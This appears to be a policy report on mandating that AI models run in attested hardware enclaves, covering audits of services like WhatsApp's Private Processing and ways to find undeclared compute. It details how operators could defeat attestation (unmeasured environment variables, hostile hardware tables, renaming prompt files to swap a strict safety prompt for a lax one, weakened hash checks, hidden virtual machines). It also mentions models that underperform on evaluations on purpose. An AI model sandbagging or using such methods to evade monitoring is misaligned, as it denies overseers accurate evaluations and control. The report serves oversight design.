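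Apple adds other safeguards to the enclaves. Its devices accept only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, and it publishes that software for inspection. It also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak users' data, it requires attestation based on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's failure should not be enough to deceive it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

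Google's own Private AI Compute service runs on the hardened TPUs. *Private AI Compute* says the design lets features use Google's "most capable and intelligent Gemini models".

Gloria Z describes two other services in production, one from WhatsApp and one from the start-up Tinfoil. Tinfoil's enclave first runs a small program that enforces a fixed configuration, checks the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the signed report. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design and stressed that gaps in the measurement, such as omitted settings, could create vulnerabilities.

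Business products are spreading too. The Canadian developer Cohere now offers confidential inference that hides customers' data from Cohere itself, and it plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can check it (Kerner 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). NVIDIA says the companies using confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs include SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, which uses it to protect model weights on customers' premises.

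These services show that companies can run advanced proprietary models in enclaves commercially, but they don't show whether the very largest models are among them. Apple doesn't give its models' size in its announcement, and Google describes what its system permits but doesn't say which model answers a particular request.

### Could companies meet a two-to-three-year deadline?

In *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari, a researcher at the University of Chester, rates twenty ways of governing AI while it runs. Attested inference in an enclave gets the second-highest of four ratings, "near-term", meaning the technology exists but needs roughly two to three years of integration or scaling up. Ansari argues that companies could meet a mandate on that timetable by adapting enclaves that cloud providers already sell, and that the obstacle is the companies' product decisions, not missing technology.

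The evidence comes from company documents saved on 22 May 2026. Google sold confidential virtual machines and an attestation service, but did not offer enclaves through Vertex AI, its main platform for serving models to businesses. Amazon had enclaves for ordinary processors, but did not offer them through its model service, Bedrock. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference.

Apple's service on Google Cloud, NVIDIA's bare-metal option and the TPU 8tx all came after May, and 新浪网 reports that Google is extending confidential support to its cloud servers with the newest 72-GPU Blackwell racks. These changes strengthen Ansari's claim that the technology exists, but they do not show that Vertex AI customers can now get an attestation with each answer, the gap Ansari identified. The findings on Anthropic and OpenAI are more than six months old and may be out of date. Ansari's focus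 on business interfaces also leaves out Private AI Compute, a consumer service.

Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater checked only seven of the twenty. The "near-term" label refers only to the technology's availability; Ansari analyses separately whether it would withstand a hostile operator. Practical experience is also limited. In a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the research firm IDC, 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production, and 84% of respondents reported difficulty validating attestations, according to VentureBeat.

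It seems realistic for inference on NVIDIA hardware to comply within two to three years. That timeline is less certain for companies that depend on other accelerators. Google has a confidential TPU coming, but Amazon would need a new version of Trainium, a regulator that accepts server-level protection, or customers willing to move their covered models to NVIDIA's GPUs.

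## How would an inspector check that a system complies?

An inspector would compare the software measurements in attestations from a company's servers with the reference values for approved software. A program can do this in moments, but it takes far more work to decide which software to approve and make sure the measurements cover everything that affects the system's behavior.

### Auditing one chatbot service

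Suppose a company declares a chatbot that runs on 2,000 servers, and the law lets the company run only approved software. A partial model for the audit is WhatsApp's Private Processing, which uses enclaves for AI features such as message summaries. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, built it so that users could check that Meta cannot read their messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the procedure in detail.

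The company first registers its machines by giving the auditor the certificates that identify each processor and GPU, along with the location of each server. Without a register, the company could answer the inspector from a genuine chip somewhere else, including one whose root key it had extracted. Trail of Bits found this weakness when Meta hired it to review Private Processing. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) explains that nothing tied the attestations to Meta's own machines. Meta now records each server's identity when it first enrols the server and publishes a hash of the chip's certificate. That exposes later changes, but it can't show that the chip was sound to begin with. An auditor would therefore have to visit a sample of servers and request a report from each one on the spot. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability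 Standards in the Age of AI*, Ruiloba Portilla (2025) describes a further safeguard for new machines, in which the manufacturer locks the start-up process until the customer enters a secret that only the two of them know.

The developer then submits its source code, build instructions, settings and the hash of the weights. Once a reviewer approves them, someone publishes the reference values. This approval could be added to a release process like the one Meta already uses. Meta archives each new component and sends its hash to the internet company Cloudflare, which adds the hash to a log and returns a signature. Users' phones connect only to software that has this signature. Under a mandate, the company in Cloudflare's role could refuse to sign any hash that the auditor had not already signed.

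Next, the inspector requests fresh reports at random times. The timing matters because the company could restart a server with different software after a scheduled check. If a server runs unapproved software for a fraction *p* of the time, *k* random checks catch it at least once with this probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a server breaks the rules 5% of the time, 60 checks give a 95% chance of detecting it. If it breaks them 1% of the time, an inspector needs about 300 checks for the same chance. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) reports that the hardware takes three to five milliseconds to produce its evidence, so 300 checks on each of 2,000 servers would take less than an hour of machine time in total.

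The company must have only seconds to answer the inspector, or it could first restart the server with approved software. It also shouldn't be able to recognise the inspector. WhatsApp sends users' requests through an outside relay that hides their internet addresses, which stops Meta from steering a particular person to a particular machine. An inspector who connected the same way, as an ordinary customer, would be hard to steer to a compliant server.

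The inspector's software then compares the reports with the reference values, but this software can have faults too. When Trail of Bits began its review, the WhatsApp app accepted old reports, because the reports contained no fresh random number. It also accepted the firmware version stated in a report without checking AMD's certificate, and the servers did not verify the GPUs' attestations. Meta fixed all three problems. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) recommends testing such systems with deliberately bad inputs. A regulator could test its own software with reports that contain known faults.

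Finally, the inspector records each result in a public log, including requests that went unanswered. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so anyone with a copy can tell if someone later edits or deletes an entry. Cloudflare's log for WhatsApp is simpler, and users must trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly. When Hess and colleagues raised this, Meta replied that an attacker would need the cooperation of two separate parties. A regulator could reduce the risk further by having several organisations keep and compare copies.

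Different organisations could take on these jobs:

| Step | Who could do it | What others would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Register the machines | An auditor, using chip makers' certificates | The auditor inspects real machines, and chip makers certify only genuine chips |
| Approve the software | The regulator or an accredited auditor | The reviewer is skilled, discreet and independent of the company |
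| Publish reference values | The developer for its software, chip makers for firmware | The values match the approved versions, and the publisher withdraws them if someone finds a flaw |
| Request and compare reports | The regulator, an auditor or customers' apps | The checking software works, and nobody warns the company |
| Keep the log | Several outside organisations | They don't delete entries or show different people different versions |

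A cloud company could help with registration, since it knows which machines it owns, but it would be a poor choice of inspector when it also develops the model, as Google does. Chip makers already run services that check reports, but these services can be slow to withdraw trust from flawed platforms. The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) notes that in 2022, some platforms kept their "trusted" status for months after researchers disclosed flaws in them. A regulator would therefore be wise to set its own minimum firmware versions.

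The whole procedure covers only declared work, so it would miss even a second virtual machine running beside the approved one.

### Settings the measurement misses

A measurement helps an inspector only if it changes whenever the system's behaviour could change. The measurement in WhatsApp's system didn't always do so. Six Trail of Bits consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing the system, with full access to the source code and the deployed machines, and found 28 problems. Eight were high-severity, and several of the 28 involved data that the enclave loaded without measuring.

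WhatsApp's enclave read a file of environment variables after the chip had taken the measurement. Environment variables are settings that an operating system passes to a program when it starts, and one of them, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load extra code into the program. A Meta insider could have used it to run code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have passed. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables and restricts the characters in them.

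Another problem involved the tables the hypervisor supplies to describe a virtual machine's hardware, which can contain small programs. The consultants wrote a table describing a fake device. When the enclave started, its operating system ran the program in that table and wrote a value they had chosen into memory. An attacker could have used the same method to extract messages or keys. Meta replaced the start-up software with a version that checks the tables against a hash included in the measurement.

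In the third example, an insider could change how the program behaved without adding rogue code. Meta hashed each folder of model files or prompts by hashing the contents of every file, then hashing the results together in the order of the files' names. The hash did not include the names. Hess and colleagues describe a folder with one prompt for summarising long conversations and another for short ones. By renaming the files, an insider could make the program use the prompt for short conversations on long ones without changing the folder's hash. That change would be harmless, but the same method could replace a strict safety prompt with a lax one if both were in the folder. Meta had not fixed this by the end of the review. It replied that these folders contain no code that the enclave runs, and that its internal controls make the attack harder.

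These consultants were looking for ways to expose private messages, but an inspector enforcing a safety law would also care about settings that don't affect privacy, such as how confident a filter must be before it blocks an answer. Ruiloba Portilla points out that changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, can dramatically alter the model's behaviour. In the log, Meta divides the components of Private Processing into 12 categories, which include software, weights, prompts, thresholds for integrity checks and a list of trending topics. A chatbot that can search the web or use other tools may well have more kinds of component.

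Trail of Bits' rule is that an enclave should either measure each thing it loads or treat that thing as hostile. An inspector could test whether a company follows this rule by changing one setting at a time on a test server. If changing a filter's threshold changes neither the measurement nor any attached hash, the approval does not cover the filter.

### Matching the running program to its source code

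An auditor who approves source code still has to confirm that it compiles to exactly the measured program, which requires a reproducible build.

Hess and colleagues describe an attack that could happen without one. When they began their review, Meta compiled the enclave's start-up program by hand and stored it internally. That program checks the next piece of software against a 32-byte hash. Suppose an engineer replaces the start-up program with a copy that checks only the first four bytes of the hash, and slips the copy into a routine release. The new measurement goes into the log as approved, and the system works normally. Four bytes have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so the engineer can keep altering a malicious file until its hash begins with the right four bytes. The enclave then accepts the file and gives the engineer full control. Nobody would find the change by reading the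 source code, because it is the same as before.

Meta has since automated its builds and keeps records that link each program to its source. That makes it harder for one employee to cheat the company, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce the full system when Trail of Bits finished its review. A regulator, unlike the public, can require a company to show its source code to an auditor in confidence. The build then has to be reproducible only for the auditor.

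Where exact reproduction isn't practical, a common approach, described by Gloria Z, is to have a trusted service such as GitHub Actions compile the program and sign a statement of its inputs and output. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) proposes using an enclave instead. The enclave builds the program from confidential source code using a publicly known procedure, then issues a certificate containing hashes of the inputs and the result. An auditor could read the source in private and publish its hash, and anyone could then use the certificate to link the audited source to the program on the server.

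This would work well for a company that wanted to convince its customers. It is less convincing when the company may be cheating, because Akkus and Rimac assume that the build enclave is secure and that its operator is not colluding with the software's owner. They also accept some closed components, such as NVIDIA's drivers, because the maker has signed them, and an auditor would probably have to do the same.

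### Judging what the software does

Suppose the law requires a chatbot to refuse to help people make weapons. An auditor can read the code to confirm that every prompt passes through a filter. To find out how often the filter fails, the auditor has to test both the filter and the chatbot, because both are likely to be AI models and nobody can predict their answers by reading the weights.

The *Attestable Audits* prototype shows what such a test might cost. In it, a developer and an auditor put their secret materials into the same enclave. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, in Amazon's enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. They used 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. They then repeated the work without an enclave on similar processors, and with a less compressed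 version of the model on a GPU. They measured output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, eight cores, same rent as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the processor by only about 10% but more than doubled the cost, mainly because Amazon's system needs a larger machine with some cores reserved for the host. Schnabl and colleagues' summary gives the cost of an attested audit as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure matches the cost on the ordinary four-core machine. At the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

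Even that might be acceptable for an audit, which runs once per version of a model. A test of 10 million tokens would cost $580 in the enclave and $12 on the GPU. Time is the bigger problem, since the test would take 63 days in one enclave and about 14 hours on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times.

The attested result shows which model got which score on which test, but not whether the test was good or whether the model performed as well as it could. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluations, and an enclave would certify their misleading scores too.

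AI agents, which take actions such as sending email, are harder to test in advance because they can do so many things. KNOX, the system built by Duddu and colleagues, checks each action as it happens. They designed it for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies try out AI systems before release. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one.

For every request, one model writes a plan listing the exact actions to take, and a second model carries it out. Software in the enclave blocks any action that differs from the plan and restricts which operating system functions the agent can use. A third model judges whether sending personal data would break European or American privacy law. For example, a hospital's agent might be allowed to send a patient's test results to an insurer for payment, but not to a marketing firm. The enclave links all the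 actions and judgments into one record, covered by a single hardware report, so several regulators can check it independently.

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, using 400 scenarios with simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. The agents used three open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion weights. The exact comparisons with the plan produced no errors, but the judge was less reliable. It blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the agents but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it allowed 90% to 96% of lawful ones. A regulator that relied on such a judge would also have to audit it.

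Building, hashing and signing the record in KNOX added less than 1% to the running time. This excludes the judge's own computation and the slowdown from using an enclave, which Duddu and colleagues put at under 7% based on earlier benchmarks. The system's measurement also has a gap, because the hardware report does not directly show that the operating-system restrictions for a particular request were switched on. Duddu and colleagues suggest a way to add these restrictions to the measurement but have not yet built it.

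Neither experiment shows that an inspector could audit a frontier model. A model with a trillion weights is at least 70 times larger than any model tested and has to run across many GPUs. The experiments also involved no secret commercial software, live customers or weekly updates. The attackers in the KNOX tests planted malicious instructions in material the agent read, and nobody played a developer trying to fool the regulator.

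Secrecy could make a real audit harder still. Meta offers its compiled software to outside researchers but keeps its models and system prompts private. Hess and colleagues report that only security partners bound by confidentiality agreements can see the weights. Gloria Z leaves open whether an auditor can judge a system properly when parts of it are hidden. Weights seem easier to keep secret than code, because an auditor mainly needs to run them. But the auditor would have to read the system prompt and the software around the model, so a mandate would probably have to require access to both and penalize leaks.

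### How many updates would need approval?

Meta updates the base software of Private Processing every week, mostly to pick up the latest fixes to the Linux kernel. Its log categories allow a rough estimate of how many approvals a similar service would need in a year:

| Component | Approvals a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two base systems | 104 | Meta's weekly schedule |
| Two applications | 52 | Assumes an update to each every two weeks |
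| System prompts | 12 | Assumes monthly updates |
| Integrity rules, integrity database and runtime cache | 36 | Assumes monthly updates to each |
| Model weights | 4 | Assumes quarterly updates |
| Total | 208 | |

Halving the assumed rates gives 156 approvals, and doubling them gives 312. The estimate leaves out routine data that a program could check, such as the list of withdrawn components, which Meta publishes every three hours. A regulator responsible for ten such services would have to handle about 2,000 approvals a year, or eight every working day.

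Nobody could fully review every update. Trail of Bits' first review took 60 engineer-days, and reviewing every update at that rate would keep more than 50 people busy all year for one service. NCC Group (2025) examined the same system, mainly by reading source code, and needed 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider. After a thorough first review, auditors would have to look only at what had changed. Checking Meta's fixes took Trail of Bits five engineer-days, which is still far too long for a weekly release.

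Slow approval can also make a service less safe or stop it. To keep outdated software out of use, WhatsApp's app rejects a base system if its log signature is more than three weeks old. Under the same rule, a month-long review would shut the chatbot down unless the log's keeper re-signed the old version.

The law could let developers install urgent security patches immediately and have them reviewed afterwards. The log would show exactly what had run in the meantime, although a company could abuse the exception to run a forbidden version for a few days. On the figures above, half of all approvals are for weekly patches to the base systems, so a fast route for those alone would help a great deal. Developers could also put the legally required parts, such as the filter and the audit log, into a small component that rarely changes. Auditors would examine that component closely and check everything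 else less strictly, as long as they confirmed that no request could bypass the component.

### Which standards could an inspector apply?

An inspector could assemble much of the technical procedure from existing standards, but those standards don't define what counts as passing. The Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture defines the roles. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, a framework that Gloria Z recommends, covers the security of the build process. CoRIM is a draft format for publishing reference values.

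Few manufacturers use CoRIM so far, according to Unmitigated Risk, which compares this to what happened with an older security chip, the Trusted Platform Module. Millions of business computers have one, and it can report which software a machine started with. But the reports were hard to use because nobody built a system for distributing the correct reference values at scale. A mandate could address this by requiring chip makers and software suppliers to publish reference values before companies may use their products in covered systems.

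The draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in May 2026 comes closest to a worked example. In it, Bartock and colleagues list conditions that an enclave might have to meet before it receives a decryption key: an approved version of the model, up-to-date firmware and verified hardware. An inspector could turn these conditions into a checklist. A regulator could also set the policy for either the key broker or the key-management system, and the developer could set the policy for the other.

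The draft would need many additions to serve as an audit standard. It describes a single prototype, which runs a sample health model on an Intel-based virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud, and presents it as only one possible approach. The prototype relies on Intel's services, and one of the draft's three authors works for Intel. To keep the demonstration simple, the prototype skips a certificate check and stores passwords in an unencrypted file, which the draft advises against in real systems.

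Bartock and colleagues wrote for organisations that want to protect their own models and data from a cloud provider. These organisations already know what their software should do and can choose their own reference values. A regulator would have to add rules on which settings the measurement must cover, how to prove where a program came from, how often to request reports and how quickly to review an update. It would also need a test with a pass mark for each safeguard the law requires.

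## How would a regulator find AI running outside enclaves?

A regulator would have to start by tracking AI chips, because attestations come only from machines that a company chooses to declare. It would need to know how many chips exist, where they are, and whether the declared work accounts for the time they spend running. Existing methods could probably expose a large undeclared operation inside a known data centre. They would be much less effective against small operations, and even less effective against AI running on gaming computers or in other countries.

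### How valid attestations can leave work out

Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor can start a second virtual machine beside the approved one that runs a different model or lacks the monitoring software. The approved machine can't detect the second one, and its attestations remain valid.

The operator could also take GPUs out of confidential mode at night and run ordinary software on them, leave some servers out of its declaration, or buy chips that nobody else knows about. It could declare that a job needed 100 GPUs when it needed 99, and use the spare one for something else. To establish that the declarations are complete, a regulator therefore needs an upper limit on how much computing power they leave unexplained.

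Even a small unexplained share can matter. Take a data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers. The company reports 99% of the capacity honestly and uses the other 1% for secret training:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Gloria Z chose 10²⁴ operations because it is the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The same leak matters less under a higher threshold, because the hidden chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and over 300 years to reach the 10²⁷ that Aguirre proposes as a cap on training. The calculation also assumes that the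 chips run at full speed, but training usually reaches less than half of that, so the real times would be at least twice as long.

A company running an unapproved chatbot on the hidden chips would be breaking the law from the first day. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, or about 2 × 10¹² for a trillion-weight model. At a tenth of their full speed, the chips could produce 5,000 tokens a second, enough to serve about 100 people at once at 50 tokens a second each.

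### Registering and locating chips

A chip register would give each AI chip a number at the factory and record its sales, moves and destruction. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an earlier review of the same kinds of mechanism, Ansari (2026) considers such a register achievable in the near term. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, so the regulator would have few factories to watch. Chip makers could also base the register on the identities they already certify for attestation.

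The register would be weakest for chips sold before it existed and for chips with false paperwork. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough to fill half of the example data centre. Customs statistics can help investigators spot suspicious trade routes, but they don't show where an individual chip ended up.

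A regulator can check roughly how far a chip is from a trusted server by having the server send the chip a random challenge and time the reply. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 microseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3 kilometres in total and the chip is within about 1.5 kilometres of the server. Delays only make a chip look farther away than it is, so an operator can't make a distant chip seem close unless someone near the server has extracted the chip's key and can answer for it.

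An ordinary attestation is too slow for a check this precise. The hardware in the KNOX experiments took three to five milliseconds to produce attestation evidence, and light can travel 750 kilometres and back in five. The chip would instead have to send a short answer immediately and sign a record of the exchange afterwards. The regulator would also need a timing device at or near each data centre.

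Current proposals are less ambitious. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers around the world could locate chips for less than $1 million over several years. Many chips would be hundreds of kilometres from the nearest server, and a reply that takes 10 milliseconds proves only that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Such a reply could show that a chip sold to a distant country hasn't reached China, but not which building it is in.

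Neither method reveals what a chip is doing, so a correctly registered chip can pass every location check while running a forbidden model. But when a registered chip stops responding, the regulator knows which owner to ask.

### Metering power and network traffic

Chips use electricity whether or not their owner declares the work. Suppose each chip in the example, including its share of the server, draws 1.3 kilowatts. The data centre's computers would draw 13 megawatts, and the hidden 1% would draw 130 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. Based on Ansari's figures, training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, took a similar amount of power, about 150 kilowatts on average.

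A meter on the whole building would probably miss the hidden work, because demand from legitimate users can easily change the load by more than 1%. Meters on individual racks would be more useful, because an inspector could investigate any rack that a company declares idle but that draws full power. Governments can search for undeclared sites by looking for large electricity connections and using infrared images to find waste heat. But power use alone doesn't distinguish AI from climate modelling or other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often such detection raises false alarms.

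Network meters are better at detecting training than inference, because chips that train a model together normally exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot mostly sends text. Sending 5,000 tokens a second takes only about 20 kilobytes a second, less than a high-quality music stream. Training may also be getting harder to detect this way, because start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

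Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a more powerful kind of network meter in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Special hardware in the data centre's network equipment would record cryptographic commitments to all the traffic. A commitment works much like a hash, in that it doesn't reveal the data but prevents the company from later presenting different data as the original. Because these devices don't require new AI chips, Harack and colleagues think engineers might be able to build and deploy them after several months of focused work. The cost and difficulty of using them at scale are still open questions.

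The most direct meter would be on the chip. The H100 already has counters that track operations, memory use and traffic between chips, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging and operators can access them through the firmware. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest form of on-chip metering against a company that wants to cheat. NVIDIA's confidential mode also switches off performance counters that could leak secrets. Chip makers would need to add a protected counter that reports only coarse totals. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

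### Classifying workloads

A cloud company can see a customer's power draw, network traffic, memory traffic and accelerator use, which is much of what it needs to guess what the customer is doing. Researchers have trained classifiers on such data, and Ansari reports 95% accuracy at identifying AI training across ten types of model. Such a classifier could expose a customer who rented machines for weather forecasting but used them to train a language model.

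The 95% accuracy was measured in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work. Accuracy falls when a customer splits training between several cloud companies. A classifier that recognises training may also fail to detect inference, or to distinguish an approved model from an unapproved one in a data centre that runs only AI.

A classifier that correctly labels 95% of undeclared AI training jobs and 95% of other jobs could still raise mostly false alarms. If 10 out of 1,000 jobs were undeclared training, it would flag nine or ten of them and about 50 of the others, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. An inspector could use the flags to decide where to look first, but they wouldn't prove a violation.

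### Recomputing random samples

Recomputation tests whether a company really did the work it declared. The company commits to the model, inputs, outputs and computing time of every job before the auditor chooses jobs at random to check. It then supplies the original data for those jobs to an enclave or a jointly controlled data centre, which confirms that the data match the commitments, runs the jobs again and compares the results. The auditor has to allow for small differences, because GPUs can round differently when they add numbers in a different order.

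If 1% of the declared jobs are fictitious, about 300 checks will probably expose one, as with random requests for attestation. An operator could make detection harder by overstating the running time of every job by 1% instead of inventing jobs. The auditor would then have to measure running times to better than 1%, and ordinary variation between runs could easily hide a difference that small.

Idle time is a bigger problem. Demand for a chatbot falls at night, so a company might truthfully declare that its chips are idle 20% of the time. That is 20 times the capacity hidden in the example. Declared idle time leaves no output to recompute, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the chips are idle.

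Gloria Z suggests memory challenges as one source of evidence. The auditor demands a calculation that uses a model's weights, with a deadline that a GPU can meet only if those weights are already in its memory. If the declared model nearly fills the memory, there is little space for another. The challenges would have to be frequent and unpredictable, because an H100 can reload its memory within seconds and an operator could otherwise swap models between them.

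Gloria Z notes that experiments with this kind of protocol have used a small model inside a processor's enclave. They don't show how well recomputation would work on a model that runs across many GPUs and serves thousands of users.

### Arriving unannounced

An inspector at a data centre can compare the chips in the racks with the register, request an attestation from any chip on the spot, and follow cables to equipment missing from the plans. If 100 of 10,000 chips were unregistered, a random sample of about 300 would probably include at least one of them. Ansari classes physical inspection as deployable today, but it is labour-intensive and doesn't provide continuous monitoring.

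Surprise inspections matter because a company could remove unregistered chips or turn them off before a scheduled visit. The strictest audits that Ansari describes would combine short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and destructive examination of sample chips, but the researchers who proposed them don't consider them feasible yet.

Staff can reveal sites that inspectors have no reason to visit. Harack and colleagues consider interviews and other personnel checks relatively quick to set up, but too unreliable to support an agreement alone. A domestic regulator could also protect and reward employees who report hidden clusters, since a company may find it easier to disguise 100 chips than to keep everyone who installed them quiet.

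### Putting the methods together

The best combination depends on how the company hides the work:

| How the company hides 1% of its capacity | What could expose it | How it might still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered chips in the declared data centre | Unannounced inspection, rack-level power meters | It moves the chips out before inspectors reach them |
| Registered chips running ordinary software at night | Random requests for attestation, power meters | It claims the chips are idle or broken |
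| Exaggerated declarations for approved jobs | Recomputation, memory challenges | The exaggeration is smaller than the margin of error |
| Chips at an undeclared site | Sales records, location checks, reports from staff | It uses old or smuggled chips that no register lists |

Suppose the register lists 10,000 chips at a site. At a random moment, 9,700 send valid attestations, and the company says 200 are idle and 100 are under repair. The regulator can concentrate on the last 300. Rack meters should show whether the supposedly idle chips are drawing only a little power, and an inspector can go to the repair room and count. Recomputation tests whether the 9,700 were as busy as the company declared. None of these checks has to be precise to 1% of the whole building, because each covers a smaller group of chips.

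A separate site with 100 chips would still be hard to find, and it might be legal. It would perform 10¹⁷ operations a second, a tenth of the speed at which Aguirre's reporting requirements would begin. If a law applied such a threshold to each site separately, a company could stay below it by dividing its chips among many small sites. The threshold should therefore apply to all the chips that one company controls, including those it rents.

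Harack and colleagues conclude that countries could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. They assume that rival states are checking on each other and that training across many small data centres works well. A domestic regulator, unlike a foreign one, can demand sales records and get a warrant to enter a building, so it might reach a useful standard sooner, at least for the few companies that own very large clusters.

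### Open-weight models on ordinary computers

Everything so far assumes that serious AI work needs chips a regulator can list. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the best models available to the public. The gap to the true frontier is larger, because leading American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models. Still, if the gap stays this small, a mandate that covers only proprietary models would keep any given capability inside enclaves for only months.

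A company or criminal group could run one of the strongest open-weight models in an ordinary office without giving the power company reason to notice. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 as a rival to the leading proprietary systems, has 671 billion weights. Stored at four bits each, they take up about 336 gigabytes, which is too much for a laptop or any gaming card but fits on one server with eight H100s. Such a server draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly the same as a home charger for an electric car.

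A smaller model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes at four bits per weight and fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Gomes describes how programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on their own computers, where no cloud company can monitor their use. The Qwen3.5 family of open-weight models, released in February 2026, came with official instructions and compressed versions for running them locally. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of which users had adapted from others.

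These users can also remove a model's safeguards. Gomes cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that a few dozen training examples could do this within minutes. That takes too little computing power for any meter or training threshold to catch.

A regulator could try to extend the register to consumer hardware. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer GPUs are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and that a hardware-based agreement might have to cover them or limit their AI performance. Exempting weaker hardware would make the rules much easier to apply, but a significant share of AI work would escape them. The exemption seems sensible if the mandate is aimed at frontier developers, because registering millions of gamers would take a lot of effort and reveal little about the largest systems, but it would defeat the purpose of a mandate meant to stop all misuse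 of capable models.

Open-weight models are easier to find when they are run as a large public service. Serving millions of people takes many accelerators, which a regulator could detect through registers, cloud records and power meters.

### Services hosted abroad

A company could also move its covered models to a country without a mandate and serve the same customers over the internet. A foreign service that advertises openly is easy to find. An inspector can sign up as a customer and ask for an attestation, and the chip maker's certificates work the same way in every country. A foreign provider could also comply voluntarily. But without help from the host government, the regulator couldn't count the provider's chips, meter its power or make a surprise visit, so it would have little evidence that the provider wasn't also running covered models outside enclaves.

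Private use is harder to detect. If employees of a domestic company send prompts to an unattested model overseas, an outside observer sees only a small amount of encrypted traffic. A domestic service could also use an attested enclave only to pass prompts to a foreign server. The approved-software rule would help prevent this, because reviewers could require the enclave to refuse connections to unapproved models.

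Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people to informal tools and to providers outside Western regulation. The evidence for this is suggestive. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that workers ignore company bans, but they would not necessarily abandon a good legal service because it ran in enclaves. Users might hardly notice the difference if prices and quality stayed the same.

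A few governments could close much of this gap if they acted together. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited by Gomes, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in 2025 and China had about 15%. Only 30 countries had public cloud regions with GPUs. A US mandate alone would therefore reach most large clusters, at least until companies moved them. Reaching the rest would probably require China's cooperation, and smaller clusters could still appear almost anywhere.

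### What US chip rules could contribute

The United States is already building some of the tools a regulator would need, because it wants to keep advanced chips away from China. Neither of the two most relevant measures requires anyone to run AI in an enclave.

The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would make it harder to smuggle AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The department could choose from several options, including location checks over a network and periodic inspections. By the same deadline, it would also have to issue a rule requiring reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should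 be, or when someone tampers with it.

The most useful clause for an enclave mandate may be the one that allows, but does not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, and calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

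The Chip Security Act has come close to becoming law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Bloomberg, lists the Act among the three chip measures in the House's text. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes new duties for businesses to track their chips and reports that the House could vote that week. As of 8 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, and its final wording on chips may differ from the March version.

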